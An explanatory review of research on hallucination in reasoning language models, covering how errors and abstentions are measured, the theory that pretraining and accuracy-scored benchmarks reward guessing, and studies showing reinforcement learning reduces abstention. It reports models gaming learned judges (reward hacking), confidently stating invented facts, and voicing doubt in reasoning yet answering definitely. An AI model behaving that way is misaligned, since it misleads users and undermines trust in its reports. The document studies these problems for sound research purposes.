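# Reducing hallucination in reasoning models: changes to training and testing, and how well the reported gains hold up

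## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it counted?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that read exactly like true ones. Reasoning models, a newer kind that works through a problem at length before answering, still hallucinate. Since August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, several developers have reported that their reasoning models hallucinate much less. In September 2025, OpenAI claimed in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer hallucinations, but conceded that they still occur. How much such a claim means depends on what the developer counted, and not all developers count the same thing.

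### Invented facts and contradicted texts

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three chatbots in November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

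Researchers call this kind of invention an extrinsic hallucination. When the model instead contradicts a text that the user has supplied, they call it an intrinsic hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections, which is an extrinsic hallucination. In the second, a user supplies a document claiming that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true. Models can also contradict the prompt on very simple questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there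 is only one.

The Mars example points to a disagreement about what an answer should be checked against. Bang and colleagues measure hallucination against the model's training data and the user's input, and they call truth about the world factuality. On their definition, a model whose training data end in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, although by the end of 2024 the answer was false. The distinction helps developers because newer information can correct an outdated model, while a model that invents answers has to learn when not to answer. The definition is hard for outside testers to apply because they seldom know what the training data contained. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Users who want to know whether an answer is true need it checked against the world,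 which is what tests of general knowledge mostly do.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers build these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text well but does not yet behave like an assistant.

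Post-training is everything the developer does to turn the base model into the finished model. Usually the developer first fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this step, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a second neural network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from a check of whether the answer is right. Reasoning models get much of their skill from the second kind of reward.

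*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it first. The training problems covered mathematics, coding and logic. A standing instruction, reproduced in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), told the model to think between two tags before answering. The model made several attempts at each problem. A program gave an attempt an accuracy reward if its final result was correct, which is easy to check when the model must write the result in a fixed place such as a box. It gave an equally weighted format reward if the thinking was between the tags. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers did not use neural networks for scoring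 because, in large training runs, models learn to exploit the flaws of such a judge, which is known as reward hacking.

Over the course of this training R1-Zero's responses grew longer, as the model learned to spend more text on a problem and to go back over its earlier steps. The full DeepSeek-R1 took four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out:

1. Fine-tuning on worked solutions.
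2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards only.
3. A second fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, which mixed the model's own best solutions with material that needs no reasoning.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, with a preference network now scoring helpfulness and safety.

Before answering a question, a trained reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often a long one, in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. It learned to do this through rule-based rewards in fields where a program can verify the result, which excludes most of what people ask about the world, such as a minor politician's birthday or the holding of a court case. The rewards also depended only on the end result, so "I don't know" received no more reward for accuracy than a wrong answer did.

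### Right, wrong and abstained

When a question has one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, which means that it declines to answer or says that it does not know. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, with abstentions counted as failures. The error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share on which it abstains. The three rates add up to 100%, so the error rate can fall because the model answers more questions correctly or because it abstains more often.

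SimpleQA, a standard source of hallucination figures, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one undisputed answer each. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They included only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had got wrong. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

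SimpleQA's grader marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model adds that it is not sure. The error rate therefore includes slightly more than hallucinations, which by definition are falsehoods presented as fact. How much more is uncertain, but in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which used different questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedging was also a weak sign of error in that paper, since 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong.

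Plain accuracy also gives a model no credit for declining to answer a question whose answer it could not know. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats declining as the correct response to such questions.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two models take the same 100-question test. The Guesser answers every question, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. The Abstainer answers 50, getting 20 right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 50.

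| Measure | Guesser | Abstainer | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | Guesser |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | Abstainer |
| Wrong answers per attempt (wrong ÷ questions answered) | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | Guesser |
| Wrong answers as a share of everything not answered correctly | 50 ÷ 50 = 100% | 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% | Abstainer |

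The error rate matters to someone who wants as few falsehoods as possible over many questions. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer needs the number of wrong answers per attempt, and the cautious model does worse on that measure. The last row shows what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but not how often it lacks one. A model with 99 correct answers and one bad guess would score 100% on it, just as the Guesser does. The error rate can also mislead, since a model can bring it to zero by abstaining on every question. Some testers combine the outcomes in one score by subtracting points for errors, but they must then decide how bad an error is.

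Real models show the same reversal. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from Google, cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions because the original had wrong reference answers and heavy repetition (119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities). Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 attempted 99.3% of the questions and got 51.6% right, while the newer GPT-5 mini attempted 40.4% and got 17.3% right. So o3 answered 47.7% of all questions wrong and GPT-5 mini 23.1%, which makes GPT-5 mini look twice as safe. But of the questions they attempted, o3 got 48.0% wrong and GPT-5 mini 57.2%.

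The effect of abstention is easier to see when two models know about the same amount. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about a wide range of people, places and things. The small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of their subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained on most of the rest and Gemma hardly ever abstained. Frequent abstention also leaves users without answers. In the same test, GPT-5 mini declined 49.67% of the questions.

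The phrase "hallucination rate" is ambiguous because sources use it for different rows of the table. OpenAI uses it for the error rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses it for the last row, with partially correct answers also in the denominator. On this test, Grok 4, from the company xAI, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting both reached 39% accuracy, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. The 81% is a share of the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not get fully right, not of all its answers, so GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4 answered about 39% wrongly, about as many as it got right. Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the low hallucination rates, 26%, but it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and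 16% correctly.

### Claims and responses

A short question has one answer to grade, but a biography or an account of a disease contains dozens of factual claims. Graders can count the errors in these longer responses in two ways. At claim level, they split the text into separate claims and report the share that are false. At response level, they report the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. An answer with 19 true claims and one false one has a 5% error rate by the first method and counts as a failure by the second. Longer answers raise the response-level rate even when the claim-level rate stays the same. If every claim had an independent 5% chance of being false, 64% of answers with 20 claims would contain at least one false claim.

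OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanied GPT-5, reports errors both by claim and by response. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim, and the average response contained 7.7 correct claims. That works out to roughly one incorrect claim per response, but only about a fifth of responses had a major one, so many of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses. The response-level figure also depends heavily on what the graders counted as "major". Comparisons should also include the number of correct claims, because a model can lower its claim-level rate by stating only a few safe facts.

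Accuracy on short questions does not reliably carry over to long answers. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions alone and within a longer request, and found systematic mismatches between the answers. A model could give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life. One wrong answer also made the next more likely. Wei and colleagues had left open whether accuracy on SimpleQA would extend to long answers, and these results are a reason not to assume that it does.

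A response that abstains can still contain a false claim. For *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, researchers read 64 abstaining responses by hand. In 11 of them, the model declined to answer and then added false or invented information about something related. The sample is small, but a grader who records only whether the model abstained would score all 11 as good behaviour.

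### With search and without

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. Without search, a model must rely on what it learned in training, and its false answers are usually invented. With search, it may instead misread a page it retrieved, which is an intrinsic error. Results with search therefore depend on the search tool and how well the model reads, as well as on what the model knows.

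Results with and without tools such as search differ too much to compare safely. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, so they intend the test only for models without them. Answers to the original SimpleQA are just as easy to look up, since Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions. For long answers, OpenAI published two charts with GPT-5 that cover the same three sets of prompts. The highest rate is 5.7% in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and 37.7% in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The second chart includes more models, so comparing these maximum rates is only a rough guide. Still, a developer who compared an old figure without search to a new one with it could report a large improvement in a model that had not changed.

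## Why do pretraining and accuracy tests lead models to guess?

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such guesses in two versions of one paper, a September 2025 preprint and an April 2026 article in *Nature*. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang worked on the preprint at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala at Georgia Tech.

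Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining produces models that guess, because a model that fits its training text well will state some falsehoods even if the text contains none. Most tests then mark "I don't know" as wrong, so developers who choose models by test scores tend to keep the ones that guess. The first part rests on a theorem and the second on an argument about how developers work.

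### From judging texts to producing them

Not every possible model hallucinates. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only repeats passages from an error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues' proof about hallucination applies only to models whose output resembles the training text in a fairly weak sense.

The argument begins with a simpler task than writing, the "Is-It-Valid" problem. All plausible texts of some kind are divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A program called a classifier then has to label each text in a mixture as valid or an error. Half of the mixture is valid texts, drawn with the same frequency as in the training text, and half is errors picked uniformly at random.

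Any language model can do this job, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* article then links the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the rule mislabels.

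The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the rule can fail. One is to label an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the rule accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore produces the errors the rule accepts at least twice as often as they appear in the mixture.

The rule can also reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose the rejected valid texts account for 30% of the training text, and so for 15% of the mixture. A model that resembles its training text will also put about 30% of its own output below the threshold. There are only |V| valid texts, and those below the threshold each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can make up only a little of that 30%. Nearly all of it must be errors, so the error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate.

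The two terms that the theorem subtracts allow for the gaps in this reasoning. The first, |V|/|E|, is the maximum total probability of valid texts below the threshold. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.5%. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the term is at least 100% and the theorem gives no useful bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

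The second term, δ, measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a weather forecaster's average forecast matches how often it rains, and they call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities a model gives to whole texts, not the confidence it states to a user.

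Pretraining should make δ small. It minimises a loss that rises when the model gives low probability to text that actually occurs. If δ were not zero, multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by one suitable factor would lower the loss, so a model at a minimum has a δ close to zero.

For example, suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the rule's threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 50%. Leaving abstention aside, δ is zero and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

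A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but all of its output lies above the threshold, while the text it should resemble, which gives the date, lies entirely below. So δ is 1, and the bound drops below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors only by departing from text in which people state birthdays.

### Facts that appear only once

Pretrained models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare birthdays to pet photographs labelled with each animal's date of birth. No amount of computing power would let a program learn to predict the date from the photograph.

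For such arbitrary facts, they derive a more concrete bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the bound, also based on the singleton rate but without prompts or abstentions.

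The facts a model has seen only once can help us estimate how often it will meet facts it has never seen, using a method Alan Turing devised. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices concern people mentioned nowhere else in the pile, we can expect about 20% of further notices to concern people who are not in the pile. A model trained on the pile can only guess those people's birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues prove this in the supplement to the *Nature* article. The model's output cannot depend on answers it never saw, so they treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. On average, the rule then mislabels half of the portion of the mixture that concerns unseen facts, and Theorem 1 doubles that amount.

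The full bound also has subtractions, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a million examples, the term containing N is almost 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, less δ. With a billion examples, the term is about half a point and the guaranteed error rate rises to about 19%. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of text.

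The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. It memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses at random. These rates weight each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

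Country capitals all appear in the training data many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound does not require any errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. But a singleton rate of zero does not guarantee correct answers, because the bound only sets a minimum error rate. For example, models often invent references to publications, even though real ones tend to recur in the data. Miao and Kearns later tested how hallucination relates to the singleton rate and to calibration, and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely support the theory.

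### What the theorem leaves out

A model can make errors because it is badly suited to a task, as well as because it lacks facts. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model makes the same prediction after each. But "her mind" should follow the first and "his mind" the second, so the model must get at least half of these cases wrong, however much text it was trained on.

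Letter counting is a modern version of the problem, since models process text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK every time, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it spells the word out in its chain of thought. Reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a person's birthday if it wasn't in the training data.

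The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text has many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise the error rate further. In the 2023 version, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is whatever the source documents contain, true or not, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states something absent from Wikipedia. The newer version starts from a set of errors, which can be defined as false statements or as statements absent from the data. The bound applies under both definitions because training text that is entirely true contains no false statements.

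The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only pretrained models, and post-training can change how often a model answers. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that answers only what it can find in a question-and-answer database or work out with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use for most requests. Other theorists they cite, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan, have shown that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid text.

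### Why guessing wins on accuracy

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it does not know, so Kalai and colleagues explain separately why finished models still guess. They attribute the guessing to accuracy scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, random guesses would earn about 2.7 points and produce about 997 false dates, while a model that abstained would earn nothing.

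Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores better on average than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the right answer, provided that the test gives abstentions no credit and every question has a correct answer. Web search lets a model answer more questions correctly, but when the search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better on average.

Real scores show the same incentive. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

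### How popular tests treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at four public leaderboards to find out how common accuracy scoring is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities from Stanford and the Open LLM Leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, were collections of existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, were benchmarks with their own leaderboards. The collections contained five and six tests and shared three, so the survey covered ten tests in all.

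| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores answers | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Checks on each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
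| BBH | 23 hard tasks of various kinds | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software | Passing the software's tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
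| WildBench | Requests from real users | A model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Nine of the ten tests score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. WildBench is the exception, but it may also favour guessing. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A plain "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that is partly made up.

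Ten tests are a small sample, but they were prominent. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on five of the ten. But the survey dates from June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. The survey also covered only the featured list on HELM, though HELM includes hundreds of other tests. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA, includes a question about who probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene, and the correct answer is "I don't know". Some of the ten tests also have little to do with factual recall. For example, a model that submits a doubtful software fix on SWE-bench is guessing, but in a different way from a model that invents a birthday.

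### How leaderboards could keep hallucination alive

In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but they argue that developers use test scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods. When a new method cuts false answers but also loses some lucky guesses, accuracy falls and the method appears to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method of this kind on four frontier models, and it lowered accuracy on SimpleQA for all of them.

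They also explain why adding a few tests of hallucination has not been enough. If a model begins too many replies with the word "Certainly", one test can solve the problem, because dropping the word hardly affects its other scores. But a model that abstains more often loses points on every accuracy test. They therefore propose changing how the main tests are scored and stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question.

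This account of how companies choose models is plausible but unproven. Kalai and colleagues showed that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, that prominent tests score this way, and that one method of reducing errors also lowers accuracy. They did not compare developers who chose models by different scores, so they cannot say how much of today's hallucination comes from leaderboards. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 mini is evidence that developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards, since the model was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini and abstained far more often.

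### Objections and replies

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a preprint written as a rebuttal, disputes that better scoring can solve the problem. It attributes hallucination to the architecture, arguing that a model tracks which words go together but not what they refer to. On this view, the model has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks support, so it cannot determine when to abstain. Training might make it say "I don't know" more often, but the preprint argues that this response would also be a learned pattern of words.

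The results for GPT-5 mini count against the strong form of this objection. When left to decide whether to answer, the model attempted 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would score, it attempted 98.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, so only about 9% of the additional attempts were correct. If the model could not tell what it knew, the additional answers would have been about as accurate as the original ones. But 57% of its original answers were wrong, so its judgement was poor, which limits how much better scoring can help.

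Kalai and colleagues also argue that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence. They cite earlier research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were right.

Other researchers accept that incentives matter but list further causes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) mentions fine-tuning, ambiguous prompts and the reward models used in post-training, which may favour a plausible answer over a true one because people liked similar answers. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on new information could lower hallucination at first and raise it later. These causes would remain even if every leaderboard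 changed its scoring, although a test that penalised errors would make their effects easier for developers to see.

It is also hard to tell how much each cause contributes, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not recall the fact or had learned that guessing is rewarded. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticises the theory for naming both causes without separating them in an experiment. The paper compares questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs, so differences in its behaviour should reveal more about incentives than about missing knowledge.

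## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning make hallucination worse?

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than an older one, o1. The models' system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model, gives results on two tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test of publicly available facts about people.

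| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said the cause needed more research.

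The figures fit that explanation. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 answered 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 answered 92%. Of the 29 additional percentage points, 12 were right answers and 17 were wrong. The share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose, from 25% to 36%, as expected if o3 attempted more difficult questions that o1 had declined.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved its headlines, and pointed out that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, since OpenAI used it to train all three models. To isolate that effect, researchers have to test the same model before and after this training.

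### Why the reward discourages abstention

The suspected cause is the binary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. For example, a model trained with GRPO might make eight attempts at a hard problem, of which one is correct, three are wrong and four say "I don't know". GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.125, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the correct attempt scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The update therefore makes both the wrong answers and the honest "I don't know" replies less likely.

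If all eight attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This training therefore never reinforces abstaining, and it discourages abstaining whenever another attempt succeeds. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in accuracy tests, but here training applies it directly to the model.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) gives a more mathematical account of how binary rewards cause errors. When the model has a small probability p of answering correctly, most attempts produce no learning signal and a few produce a large one. The variance of the signal is proportional to p(1 − p). For small p, this is high only relative to the average signal, though Li and Ng call it extremely high. The variance divided by the squared average is (1 − p)/p, or 99 when p is 1%, so training is very noisy. Li and Ng also argue that the model must keep trying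 varied answers to find the rewarded ones, which raises the risk of false statements.

Their last result concerns a model that always gives the same wrong answer. It earns zero every time, so training doesn't push it towards another answer. This explains why confident errors can persist, but a model that always abstained would not be pushed to change either. The result therefore doesn't explain why a model would move from abstaining to guessing, whereas the GRPO example does.

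### Abstention before and after training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, directly tested whether reinforcement learning for reasoning makes hallucination worse. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using a binary reward and proximal policy optimization, the method from which GRPO was developed. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Before and after training, they gave the models unanswerable questions, including 600 word problems, 246 altered competition problems and 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

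Training reduced abstention for every model on every test, though the models had not abstained often to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and on 8% afterwards. Eleven of the twelve abstention rates, covering four models on three tests, ended below 10%.

Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering real problems, for instance by deleting a condition needed for the solution. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% of the alterations were correct. The table compares each model after standard training and after the mixed training.

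| Model | Abstention on unanswerable word problems | Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on 500 answerable mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

Accuracy fell more on some other tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points on a competition test with only 40 questions. The 10% mixture had little effect on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest model, which needed 30% to reach an abstention rate of about 90%. With half of the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

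Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, since training on mathematics also changed how they responded to factual questions. But the answerable test questions covered mathematics and some physics, not general knowledge. A model that had learned to decline most factual questions would also score 99% on the unanswerable ones, so the experiment cannot rule out excessive caution.

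### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at Meta, covers a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog and provides the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

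The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Abstaining is defined broadly and includes asking for clarification or adding caveats. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges the responses, and it was right 88% of the time on a human-labelled sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same. Larger models may know more facts, as OpenAI suggested for o3 and o4-mini, without being better at noticing that a question has no answer.

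The benchmark's best-known result is that reasoning versions of models abstained 24% less on average than the versions without reasoning. This average comes from two pairs of models, Llama 3.3 70B with DeepSeek's R1 Distill and Qwen 2.5 32B with s1.1. The reasoning versions did worse even on mathematics and science, often because they invented the missing information. But both reasoning versions learned to reason through fine-tuning on worked solutions, without reinforcement learning of their own. The 24% drop therefore reflects the effect of imitating long chains of thought, though this may pass on habits that the imitated model learned through reinforcement learning.

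The better evidence about reinforcement learning is a separate test of Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning and then training on people's preferences improved abstention in most kinds of question, though not where the context lacked information. Abstention fell after the final stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The results were consistent across the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

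Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models often expressed doubt in the chain of thought and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. If so, training has damaged models' ability to report uncertainty more than their ability to detect it, and better instructions should help. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention did raise recall in AbstentionBench, for models with and without reasoning.

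### Does the training also damage factual recall?

A model can hallucinate more because it abstains less or because it recalls fewer facts. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with related non-reasoning versions on SimpleQA and the trivia test TriviaQA. They found that the effect on hallucination depended on the training stages.

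Four models trained with both fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning became slightly more accurate on both tests. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Three models trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly lost accuracy, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Models trained with fine-tuning alone also lost accuracy on average. Yao and colleagues trace many failures to repetitive loops of thought and to final answers that do not match the reasoning. They also found that internal signs of uncertainty became less informative in models trained with only one of the two methods, which suggests that training can also make hallucinations harder to detect.

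Li and Ng reached a less favourable conclusion about the full combination. They compared six pairs of models on three hallucination tests, and the reasoning versions did much worse. However, four of the six reasoning models were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. A fifth was R1 itself, which Yao and colleagues had found more accurate than V3. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes this disagreement but does not resolve it.

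The two papers use different measures. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, which can rise together with the error rate, as it did for o3. In one of Li and Ng's tests, the model judges which of two candidate answers is correct, and another test measures how many answers are untruthful. Both papers also compare R1 with the finished V3 rather than with the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1, so other differences in post-training could affect the result.

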